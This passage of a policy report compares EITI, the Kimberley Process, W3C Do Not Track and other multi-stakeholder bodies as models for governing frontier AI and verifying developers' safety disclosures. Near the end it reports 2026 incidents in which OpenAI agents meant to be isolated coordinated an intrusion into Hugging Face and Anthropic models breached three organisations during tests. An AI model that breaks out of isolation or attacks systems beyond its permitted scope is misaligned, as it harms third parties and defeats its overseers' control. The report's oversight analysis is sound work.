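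A critical evaluation in 2011–2012 concluded that publishing revenues was not enough, and the EITI board first considered a rule on disclosing companies' owners in 2013. Eleven countries tested the rule until September 2015 and found that some companies would not cooperate. Innovation Forum's *Extractive sector* reports that the rule should have taken effect in January 2016, but the board failed to agree on the details at its October 2015 meeting. The Republic of the Congo in particular opposed the plan. Innovation Forum treated the 2013 decision as a commitment that EITI was abandoning, while EITI said the rule had always depended on a successful trial.

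Agreement on the rule took about three years. The board approved it in 2016 and gave countries until 2020 to comply, when the rule became fully binding.

TAI, a group of funders that supports transparency work, attributes the agreement largely to civil society. Campaigners with seats on the board looked for allies in the other constituencies. Some companies wanted to know who owned their subcontractors, and the representative of the Democratic Republic of Congo unexpectedly came to support the agreement. Outside the board, NGOs wrote technical briefings and published investigations. TAI's own members had paid for the work it was evaluating, so it had an interest in crediting the campaigners. But it also reported that nobody had a coordinated plan to help countries comply, and that some countries might be using a lack of technical capacity as an excuse.

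Outside pressure probably also helped. By late 2015, the EU countries and several others, including Mongolia and Sierra Leone, had independently decided to require disclosure of owners' names. If EITI had dropped the rule, its standard would have fallen behind the law in some of its member countries. American states have put a frontier AI body in a similar position. California already requires safety frameworks, so a weaker standard would serve little purpose there.

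EITI's record suggests that consensus doesn't always produce vague wording. Its requirement that companies name their owners is clear, although EITI needs a separate procedure to check that the names are right. Equivalent facts in frontier AI would include the date of an incident, the name of an evaluator, or the score on a particular test. An equally clear rule about whether a safeguard is adequate would be much harder to write.

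The delay is a bigger problem for AI than for mining. The owner of a mining company may stay the same for decades, so a rule that arrives seven years late is still useful. In 2019, OpenAI's latest language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and nobody could have written a sensible list of tests for the models of 2026.

### Which methods produced checkable duties

| Standard | Who wrote it | What makes companies comply | A typical duty or request |
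|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Thirteen independent experts, after consultation | The AI Act, which applies whether or not a developer signs | Report a death linked to a model within ten days |
| G7 framework | The OECD, for the G7 governments | Nothing; answering is voluntary | Describe how you identify and manage risks |
| Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media | The Partnership, with companies, media and civil society | Nothing; following it is voluntary | Be open about content that AI made or altered |
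| EITI's rule on owners | A board that seeks consensus | Member governments, which can require companies to report | Name the people who ultimately own the company |

The EU code and the EITI standard set the most specific duties, but they came from very different processes. Independent experts wrote the EU code without needing anyone's consent, while EITI's board had to negotiate until the resistance ended. In both cases, a government could make companies comply. The G7 and Partnership on AI had to attract volunteers, and both ended up with requests that a company could meet in many different ways. This suggests that wording becomes vague more because companies can decline to take part than because civil society has a seat.

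Four standards are too few to be sure of this, especially since their subjects differ so much. It is easier to write a clear rule about who owns a company than about a model's tendency to deceive. But differences in subject can't explain why the EU code is so much more specific than the G7 questionnaire, since both cover how AI developers assess and report risks.

Who wrote the standard seems to have mattered more for speed. The EU's experts wrote a whole code in nine months, while EITI's board took three years to agree on one rule. The experts had a legal deadline, but that alone probably doesn't explain their speed, because the technical standards for the same act also had a deadline and ran very late.

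A multi-stakeholder body for AI could borrow the EU's method by appointing independent drafters, letting every constituency comment, and having the board accept or reject the finished text by a fixed date. Companies would find it harder to weaken the text line by line, although under a consensus rule they could still reject all of it. Companies in Europe had less reason to hope the code would fail because, as The Decoder noted, the Commission could have written its own rules if the code had been late or inadequate. New York's new office might be able to use its rule-making power as a similar threat. A company on the board would then have to compare the draft with the rules the office was likely to write, rather than with no new rules.

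## Where consensus bodies stall

Under a consensus rule, a text has no effect until every bloc on the board accepts it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He used the term to compare presidencies and parliaments, but the same reasoning applies to a board on which companies, government and civil society must all consent.

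### What three vetoes leave room for

Suppose a board has to decide how much developers must publish about failed safety tests, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). In this hypothetical example, companies want a rule of 3, the government 5 and civil society 9. Each prefers whichever of two rules is closer to its ideal.

Suppose the current rule is 2 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. The companies' ideal is 3, so they will only accept a new rule between 2 and 4. The government would accept anything between 2 and 8, and civil society anything stricter than 2. If all three must agree, the new rule has to fall between 2 and 4. If the government and civil society could outvote the companies, they could adopt a rule as strict as almost 8.

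The range changes a great deal with the starting rule:

| Rule already in force | Companies accept | Government accepts | Civil society accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| 6 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 10 | Nothing |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

The board cannot replace a rule of 6, because a stricter one would be further from what companies want and a laxer one further from what civil society wants. The same goes for any rule from 3 to 9. Such a rule stays in force until a member changes their mind or leaves, even if the technology has made it obsolete.

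The outcome therefore depends heavily on the legal default. If the legislature sets the default at 6 before the board meets, it will stay at 6. If the legislature sets it at 10, companies and the government would both like to relax the rule a lot, but civil society won't accept anything below 8.

A weak law can leave civil society worse off than no law if the board is the only way to strengthen it. Companies want some disclosure themselves, so if civil society can make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they will accept almost 6 when the fallback is no rule (0), but only 4 when it is a weak law (2). Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this effect of the fallback in 1978. If companies write the offer instead, they will propose 3 in both cases.

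Adding a constituency does not always make agreement harder. Academics who wanted a rule of 4 would not affect the outcome, because they would accept anything the other three accept, but investors who wanted a rule of 1 would block any increase from 2. So the number of seats matters less than how far apart the most opposed members are.

The model leaves out bargains across several issues, such as companies accepting more detail in return for later publication. It also leaves out the possibility that members quit. If the government and civil society outvote the companies and adopt a rule of 7, the companies can leave a voluntary body, and the rule then applies to nobody. Majority voting stops a company from blocking the text, but it usually takes a law or an important customer to make the company comply.

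### Facial recognition: the privacy groups leave

In February 2014 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition. The two sides disagreed mainly about consent. The privacy groups thought that in many situations a company should identify people by their faces only if they had agreed beforehand. In a letter quoted in domain-b's *Nine privacy groups to withdraw from talks over facial recognition* (2015), the groups complained that industry representatives could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which companies would need this consent.

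The groups asked companies to accept that people should be able to walk down a public street without businesses they have never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. They could not get agreement even on that "basic, specific premise", according to the joint statement quoted by Common Dreams (2015).

On 16 June 2015, after 16 months, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew from the NTIA facial recognition process. They published their reasons in EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015). Hunton (2015) lists nine signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Consumer Federation of America. It was the second time in two years that EFF had left a body of this kind, after the Global Network Initiative.

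There was no federal law on commercial facial recognition, so companies lost little by refusing to agree. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) of the Consumer Federation of America called the process inherently flawed because companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most of the leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on, partly because of state laws. Their trade associations, he said, were arguing for weaker protections. An association has to satisfy its most reluctant members, so it may take a harder line than the leading companies do. A frontier AI body could avoid this by seating developers directly, but if their bloc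 decided by consensus, the most reluctant developer would still hold back the rest.

The talks continued without the privacy groups. One industry participant thought companies could reach consensus on their own on transparency, notice and data security, and EFF replied that nobody was left to speak for consumers. The process produced best practices in June 2016. In U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), eight critics, including several of the groups that had walked out, said the text was "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'". By leaving, the groups withheld their approval from the code, but they did not stop it or make it stricter.

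### Do Not Track: the advertisers leave

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes technical standards for the web. In 2011 it set up a working group on Do Not Track, a browser setting that signals to websites that a user doesn't want to be tracked online. Sending the signal is easy, but the group had to agree on what a website should do when it receives one.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, the advertisers' joint body, made a limited proposal. Companies would keep less information about the exact pages a person had visited but could still collect and use general interests, such as "interested in travel". By July 2013 the Do Not Track working group had held eight face-to-face meetings and exchanged thousands of emails, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), but still had no agreement.

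When a group cannot agree, W3C's rules tell it to prefer the proposal that draws the weakest objections, even over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. The rules also let a chair move on after considering the dissenters' concerns. In June, the co-chairs of the Tracking Protection Working Group, law professor Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter of Intel, gave the group their own draft. On 15 July, after reading 27 comments, they decided that the group would work from this draft instead of the advertisers' text. Public Citizen's *World Wide Web Consortium Tracking Protection Working Group Text* reproduces the decision.

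The decision satisfied few of the people it was meant to bring together. Roy Fielding, an engineer at Adobe, complained that the chairs had considered objections to the advertisers' text but apparently not objections to their own. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher, left that summer because he saw no viable path to consensus. MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013) reported that Swire also resigned, to join a review of National Security Agency surveillance.

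The Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew on 17 September. Its representative, Lou Mastria (2013), wrote that after more than two years the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it was trying to prevent. He blamed Swire for abandoning W3C's normal procedure. Swire (2013) answered within hours that the group had spent far more time on the advertisers' text than on any other proposed change, and that people who lose on substance often blame procedure. Swire no longer saw a workable route to a standard that both sides would actively support.

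Mastria and Swire disagreed about who was at fault, but both thought the positions were too far apart. On the day of the walkout, two other advertising associations wrote that they would stay, and W3C's chief executive thanked them (Jaffe, 2013).

The group eventually finished its documents. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a website should do when it receives the signal, but W3C published it only as a note, not as a standard. The group closed on 17 January 2019. In a draft of its closing statement, Fielding (2018) explained that too few companies had adopted the work, and that neither browser makers nor other companies had shown signs of planning to.

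California later did part of the group's job by requiring businesses covered by its privacy law to treat a similar browser signal as a valid request to stop selling a visitor's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored such signals.

### The Kimberley Process: two words in seven years

The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds to keep "conflict diamonds" out of legitimate trade. Governments, the diamond industry and civil society set it up in 2003, but industry and civil society are observers without votes, so only governments decide. It has 60 participants, representing 86 countries because the EU counts as one, and any participant can block a change to the definition of "conflict diamonds".

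That definition covers diamonds that rebel movements sell to finance wars against legitimate governments. Attacks on miners by a government's own soldiers do not make the diamonds "conflict diamonds". Civil-society organisations have been trying to change this for years, but a three-year reform effort ended in 2019 with only minor changes. In IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019), the coalition's coordinator described governments losing themselves in "excruciating discussions on rules, procedures". Governments failed again after the head of the industry's council told them in 2022 that another failure was "not an option".

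At the Kimberley Process's 2023 meeting, Ukraine asked participants to examine whether Russian diamonds were paying for the invasion. Russia, the world's largest producer, refused to support a communiqué that mentioned the request. The meeting ended without an agreed communiqué for the first time, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. Russia had in effect vetoed an official record of a complaint against itself. A frontier AI body would run the same risk if a developer could block discussion of its own incident.

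A breakthrough seemed close in May 2025, when fifteen African producing countries proposed a wider definition. But Western governments wanted the definition to cover violence by state forces too, and many African producers said this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. Talks collapsed that November in Dubai. IDEX Online's *Sunk* quotes Jaff Bamenjo, who coordinates the civil-society coalition, as calling state forces "the only bone of contention". His coalition had sided with the Western governments against the African text.

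The simple model cannot easily explain this. The African proposal was apparently closer to what Western governments wanted than the existing rule was, so under that model they should have accepted it. Perhaps they expected a partial reform to last. If a rule of 4 will be impossible to change later, a member hoping for 8 may prefer to keep a bad rule that embarrasses everyone.

The industry's president, Feriel Zerouki, gave a harsher explanation before the vote, warning that some participants were setting impossible conditions so that reform would fail, according to Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025). The EU diplomatic service's statement *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025) defends the EU's position on the principle that diamonds must never fund conflicts of any kind, including violence by states. Both motives may have been present,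 and an outsider can't easily tell them apart.

Participants at the Dubai meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). India eventually took the job and hosted the latest plenary in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. On the opening day, the new president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, asked for "a decision on two words" and no more reform cycles, as IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reported. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists the four decisions that participants adopted, none of which concerns the definition. Two deal with secretariat funding, one covers what to do when there is no vice-chair, and one makes Armenia the next vice-chair.

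Global Witness and IMPACT, a Canadian organisation, helped create the Kimberley Process but left it in 2011 and 2017 respectively. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition has stayed, but its closing speech in Dubai, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), was not hopeful. The coalition had spent more than eight years pushing for a reference to "systematic or widespread violence".

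The Kimberley Process can still apply its 2003 rules, but it cannot update them. In 2024 it admitted Uzbekistan and readmitted the Central African Republic after a ban of about ten years, and every participant filed its trade statistics for 2025. The comparison with AI has limits, since a board with three constituencies would have far fewer vetoes than sixty governments. But a frontier AI standard would need updating much sooner than a definition of conflict diamonds. For example, a body that defined an incident in 2023 might not have thought of a group of agents breaking into another company during a test.

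### The EU's standards committee: late, and the law waited

In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, once the Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's official journal. The work went to a joint committee, JTC 21. Most of it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than what frontier developers disclose.

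CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies, and hundreds of experts take part in the work of their joint committee, JTC 21. Adam Leon Smith, who has followed the work closely, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The national bodies hold the votes, while trade unions and consumer organisations can take part at European level without a vote.

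Outsiders have trouble following the committee's work because its drafts are confidential. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European trade union confederation publishes to widen participation, has to refer readers to their national standards body for details. A case before the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, touched on this secrecy and on the diversity of the committee's experts.

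The standards were due by August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026 and that the first drafts still needed editing, a Commission assessment, consultations and votes. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources, a tight timetable, requirements with no precedent in existing standards, and the need for consensus among so many different people. The need for consensus was therefore only one cause, and nobody has shown how much of the delay a simpler voting rule would have avoided.

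In October 2025 the organisations' technical boards asked the committee to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called the measures exceptional. Several key participants opposed them, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

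Companies cited the delay as a reason to postpone the law. Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, argued that policymakers should give companies the same breathing room that policymakers had given themselves, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025. The postponement became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

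The companies' complaint was fair, because it is hard to comply with a law without detailed instructions. But the result sets a bad precedent. Companies with experts on a committee now know that if its work runs late, the duties may be delayed too. This gives them an incentive to slow the work down, although there is no good evidence that anyone has done so on purpose.

### Scope, delay, exit and exhaustion

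The Kimberley Process is the clearest case of a dispute over scope. Its members agreed on a certificate and how to issue it, but not on which violence it should cover. The Do Not Track group similarly tried to write detailed rules before agreeing on what "tracking" meant. A frontier AI body could easily start with reporting forms and put off deciding whether "incident" includes a near miss. EITI's advice to begin with a narrow subject helps here only if the members first agree on what that subject is.

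Delay helped companies most in the facial-recognition talks and in the EU committee, because they could carry on as before while the talks continued. When a strict rule already applies, delay helps the rule's supporters instead, and companies are the ones who want a quick agreement. Frontier developers in California are somewhere in between, since the law already binds them but sets no common list of tests.

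The effect of a walkout depended on who left. When the privacy groups walked out of the NTIA talks, companies finished the code without them. When the Digital Advertising Alliance left W3C, the remaining members could still write a text, but they had lost much of the industry they expected to follow it. A company that leaves a voluntary body withdraws its compliance, so its threat to leave is stronger than that of an NGO, whose departure takes away some of the body's credibility, as Access Now's did at Partnership on AI.

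Exhaustion is harder to see, because tired members often stop answering. In the autumn of 2013, W3C asked the Do Not Track group whether it should go on. A small majority of the 43 people who replied wanted to continue in some form, and nearly half had no confidence in the process. Another 66 didn't reply, according to International e-news' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* (2013). Some of them may have been busy or indifferent, but a group isn't working well if most of its participants don't answer a question about whether it should continue.

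Mayer had already written that he could no longer justify the "substantial time, travel, and effort". Even Swire, the chair, had put almost all his other professional work on hold at his own expense. A small organisation that loses its only specialist this way may be unable to contribute effectively to the talks, even if it keeps its seat.

### What people have tried

Deadlines are the most common remedy, but by themselves they have done little. The Do Not Track group agreed to have a text ready for final comments by the end of July 2013. The date pushed the chairs to make a decision, but it didn't bring the two sides closer. The EU committee's deadline was tied to a law whose duties were then postponed. A deadline works better if missing it leads to something the slower side dislikes. The Commission said in 2025 that it might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were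 late, as Euronews (2025) reported. That could have been such a threat, but the postponement removed most of the pressure. The threat behind the EU's code of practice, that the Commission would write its own rules, was more credible.

A chair can get a group past endless drafting by producing a text. W3C's chairs did this for Do Not Track, defended their text in about forty pages, and kept the work going for years. The effort failed because websites were free to ignore the result. Consumer Watchdog's *Ad Industry Hints It Will Ignore W3C's Do-Not-Track Recommendation* warned of this immediately after the chairs' decision. The method would probably work better in a body whose rules a regulator enforces.

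India wanted the Kimberley Process meeting in New Delhi to produce a communiqué that everyone agreed to, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026), but the outcome appeared in a weaker form, a statement by the chair. Such a statement gives the public a record of the meeting but cannot change a definition.

Handing the work to a small group is faster, and the EU committee's plan kept a public enquiry as the final step, so outsiders can still object before publication. Critics quoted by CMS feared that the plan would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. It could also make exhaustion worse, because the experts most active in a committee are probably those whose employers can afford to lend them. A group drawn from them may leave out the organisations that were struggling to keep up. Paying civil-society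 experts to join the drafting group would be a cheap fix.

A fallback vote ends the deadlock by giving the decision to whoever is in the middle. In the example with ideals of 3, 5 and 9, if any two of the three constituencies can pass a rule, only a rule of 5 is stable, because two of them will always agree to move any other rule closer to 5. The government holds the middle position in this case. On a board without government seats, academics or investors might hold it, and companies and campaigners would both have good reason to care who appoints that group.

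Voting would not have prevented every stall. Members of the African producers' association account for about 60% of the world's rough diamonds, and Russia for nearly a third, so Western governments could hardly run a certification scheme after outvoting both. The EU's national standards bodies do vote on finished standards, but the committee lost most of its time before a standard was ready for a vote.

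A more limited rule might suit a frontier AI body, such as requiring an overall majority and the support of at least a third of each constituency. A single developer could not block a decision, but companies as a group could, so they would have less reason to leave. A member should also have no vote on whether the board discusses that member's conduct, which would address the problem Russia created in 2023.

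Whether an expiry date keeps rules from freezing depends on what applies after a rule expires. If a level 6 rule lapses and the law falls back to level 2, companies can refuse anything above level 4, and civil society loses ground simply because the rule expired. If a regulator such as New York's new office can write a temporary level 6 rule when the board fails to renew its own, companies gain nothing by waiting.

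## Whether the body can check that disclosures are true

Even a precise disclosure standard doesn't guarantee that companies' answers are true and complete. EITI can check many answers because a mining payment leaves a record with both the company and the government. Most internal AI tests leave a record only with the company, so a body for frontier AI would need other ways to check many disclosures.

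### How EITI checks a payment

Each national group first decides which payments are large enough to check. A UK EITI (2025) meeting note from 6 February lists this among the group's duties. The government must also publish its total revenue from these companies by type, unless there are serious practical obstacles.

Each company then tells an independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, what it paid. Government agencies separately tell the administrator what they received. Tax secrecy could prevent agencies from sharing this, so companies in Britain sign a waiver that lets the tax authority hand over its record of their payments, as UK EITI's *EITI Reporting Templates and Guidance for companies* explains.

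Here is an invented example with three mining companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Company reports paying | Government reports receiving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Company B | 25.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Company C | 12.0 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 77.0 | 74.5 | 2.5 |

The administrator checks each company separately, because C's difference offsets part of B's in the total. C had put a fee of 0.5 under the wrong heading. B's receipts show that it paid 2.0 on 30 December and that the treasury recorded the money in January. That leaves 1.0 from B that the treasury can't find, about 1.3% of what the companies say they paid. The administrator publishes the gap, and journalists or prosecutors can ask where the money went.

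If an official stole that 1.0, he could hide the theft only by persuading B to report a smaller payment or by claiming the money had arrived. The method works because the two sides rarely have the same reason to lie.

Comparing the two sides' figures misses anything neither side reports, such as a bribe paid into a private account. It also can't show whether the country sold its mining rights too cheaply. And if both sides keep bad accounts, their figures may match and still be wrong. EITI's *Data quality and assurance* therefore tells national groups to review how companies and agencies audit their accounts, and to agree on what assurances they will give the administrator. Neglecting or failing to document this step has been a common reason for countries to fall short of the standard.

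Germany's administrator found no notable differences when it made this comparison for the country's first two reports, according to D-EITI's *Description of the approach to ensure the quality of the published information* (2025). If German companies and tax offices keep good records, checking every payment there brings little benefit.

### What Validation adds

Every few years, EITI also reviews whether a country is following the standard as a whole, in a process called Validation. Under the model EITI introduced in July 2025, assessors examine what the country has published and consult officials, companies and civil society. The country can comment on its assessment before the international board decides.

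EITI scores each requirement out of 100, based on six categories from "very poor" to "leading". It averages these scores within three components: stakeholder engagement, outcomes and impact, and transparency. A country with 90, 75 and 60 on the three would score 75 overall. It could then earn up to three extra points, for example by using EITI to tackle corruption. Very low scores can lead to suspension.

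A good overall score doesn't mean that every published figure is right. The country in the example gets 75 despite fairly weak data, because transparency counts for only a third of the score. UK EITI's *What is EITI?* reports that Britain scored 90 in a Validation that began in 2021, under an older scoring system. That score is good evidence that Britain ran the process well, but little evidence that any particular payment figure is right.

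Countries that score "limited" or better wait two to five years for their next Validation. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in two years, so a body for AI would have to check each major release or have someone working inside the company.

### When only the developer has a record

EITI sometimes has only one record too. On 20 February 2025, a UK EITI subgroup discussed whether it could reconcile the fines and penalties that companies pay. The meeting note (UK EITI, 2025) says that when comparing company and government records isn't feasible, a country must publish what the company or the government discloses on its own. The note quotes advice that this is better than publishing nothing, but that the group would have to agree on why it could not compare the records.

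Most safety disclosures start in this position. When a developer tests whether a model can help design a pathogen, it uses its own staff and computers, and nobody outside receives anything. A body could borrow EITI's fallback by labelling each claim in a system card as checked by an outsider or supported only by the developer. This would cost little and would at least stop readers from treating the two kinds as equally reliable.

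A better remedy is to have an outsider repeat the test, which creates a second record. Outsiders have found faults even in systems they could only use as customers. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). But customers can't test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off.

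Two honest testers can also get different results, which makes a comparison harder to interpret than in mining. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a dangerous task in 10 of 50 attempts, and an outside tester finds 15 of 50. If the attempts are independent and the model is equally capable both times, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. With the same success rates over 500 attempts each, it would arise by chance only about one time in 4,000. The outside tester therefore needs enough computing power to run many attempts, and access to the same version of the model and the same tools.

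Repeating a test can show that a published result is roughly right, but it won't uncover tests that the developer ran and didn't disclose. An evaluator inside the company has a better chance of finding those. In September 2026, Amodei called for "embedded" outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator with an employee's access could search internal messages, see which tests staff had run and talk to the people who ran them. The evaluator in Anthropic's earlier legislative proposal would depend more on what the company chose to write down.

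Embedded evaluators are at high risk of capture because they see the same colleagues every day and need their goodwill. A multi-stakeholder body could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all developers, and rotating them between companies.

Employees may come forward with evidence themselves. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) adds these protections to the state's Labor Code for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers or violations of the act to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list does not include a private standards body, so an employee who took the same evidence to its civil-society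 members could not rely on these protections. Legislators could add a recognised body to the list. Even then, an absence of complaints would not be evidence that a disclosure was complete.

Some facts about AI do have a second record. A company that rents computers to a developer knows roughly how much computing the developer used, though Google has no such supplier because it owns its data centres. An outside evaluator knows when it got access to a model, for how long, and what it found. A body could use EITI's method to check disclosures about these evaluations. The developer would list every outside evaluation of a model, each evaluator would separately list its own work, and an administrator would compare the lists. This would catch a developer that left out an unfavourable evaluation. Evaluators often sign secrecy agreements, so developers would first have to sign a waiver like the British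 tax waiver. The EU's code of practice, which makes outside evaluation the default, should increase the number of facts a body could check this way.

### Two incidents from 2026

An intrusion into another organisation also leaves two records, one with the developer and one with the victim. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest that the victim's record can be useful.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
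|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | During tests dating back to April |
| Who knew first | Hugging Face | Unclear |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Delay before disclosure | Three days | Up to about four months |
| When the developer knew | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Unclear, but by 30 July |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI gives the date in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked anybody, it could have honestly answered no. Most verification proposals are designed to catch developers that hide what they know. Such a check would have found nothing wrong here, but comparing OpenAI's answer with Hugging Face's logs might have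 shown that the answer was wrong.

However, the victim alone could not explain the attack. On 26 August, METR published a short independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Outsiders could establish this only with material from the developer's side. The public got this account just over six weeks after the attack ended.

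In Anthropic's case, three of its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and it ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but it did so two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when every developer had a strong reason to review its old tests. Two cases are also too few to show how often developers find such incidents without outside prompting.

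A body could make better use of victims' records by letting any organisation report a suspected AI intrusion, then asking each developer to search its logs for the same addresses and times. Developers would have to answer by a deadline, even if they found nothing.

### What the Global Network Initiative's board sees

Civil-society members of the Global Network Initiative's board already review confidential reports on large technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies due for assessment in the current cycle, and all three have also published frontier AI safety frameworks. These three have therefore accepted that an NGO can help judge them on material the public never sees.

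An outside assessor examines each company every two or three years. The Initiative accredits the assessors, but the company picks one from the list and negotiates the price. If a member doubts that the assessor is independent, the board decides by a simple majority, so the companies can't veto the objection. Assessors must also agree not to take a job with the company for 12 months afterwards.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes a two-part assessment. In the process review, the assessor answers a long list of questions about the company's policies, such as how its directors oversee human rights. The assessor then looks at how the company applied those policies in about eight cases, typically including four government demands to remove content or hand over data.

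Members from outside the companies suggest a list of cases for the assessor to examine, and the company and the assessor make the final choice together. If they drop a suggestion, the assessor has to name it in the report and explain why, so a company can't quietly avoid an embarrassing case that campaigners know about.

The company has much more control over the evidence. It may write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then checks. The company also gets two chances to correct mistakes and remove confidential material. The assessor must state whether it had enough access and describe any missing information that materially affected its work. At the review meeting, committee members can question the company and the assessor, but they may not seek anything the company has kept out of the report.

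A task force of the Global Network Initiative first decides whether a company is making "a good faith effort" to follow the Initiative's principles, "with improvement over time", and the full board makes the final decision. They are judging effort, so a company could pass after handling some demands badly. The Initiative accepts in its *Assessment FAQ* that its board can't determine whether a company responded properly to each of the thousands of demands it gets in a year.

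The public gets the board's decision on each company and a general account of what members learned. Most published cases are anonymous, and a company can exclude any non-public information it shared with the board. Within six months, each company also announces its own result in a format it chooses.

All three companies in the first round of Global Network Initiative assessments passed, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. All five in the second round also passed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. Members who read the reports may know whether the companies behaved well or the standard was easy to meet, but they can't disclose this, and outsiders can't tell from the results alone.

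An AI body could adopt this system and improve how it selects cases. Campaigners often hear about censorship because somebody's website or account disappears, but they have no similar way to hear about an internal test, so their representatives could draw tests at random from the developer's log. If a developer had misreported 10 of 200 tests, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about two times in three. An engineer would then have to compare the sampled results with what the developer disclosed. The sample is useful only if the log is complete, so the developer's software should record every test automatically, and an embedded evaluator should check that it does.

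### Who may verify in California

California came close to giving civil society a formal place in verification. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. The bill had changed a great deal by the time the governor signed it.

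| Version of SB 813 | Who would verify | Who would designate them | Civil society's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" | The Attorney General | Each organisation would audit its civil-society representation every year |
| January 2026 | "Independent verification organizations", which could be multi-stakeholder partnerships | A new state commission | No reserved place; it could comment on the commission's findings |
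| June 2026 | AI auditors, the best of them designated as verification organisations | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | One of seven seats on the commission |
| As signed | AI auditors designated as verification organisations | The Government Operations Agency | One of nine groups that the agency may consult |

The first version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if one of the private organisations had certified their models, much as in Dean Ball's plan (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). Each organisation would have reported annually to the Attorney General on its board, funding and civil-society members (analysis in California Legislature, *SB 813*). This version was the closest to a multi-stakeholder body.

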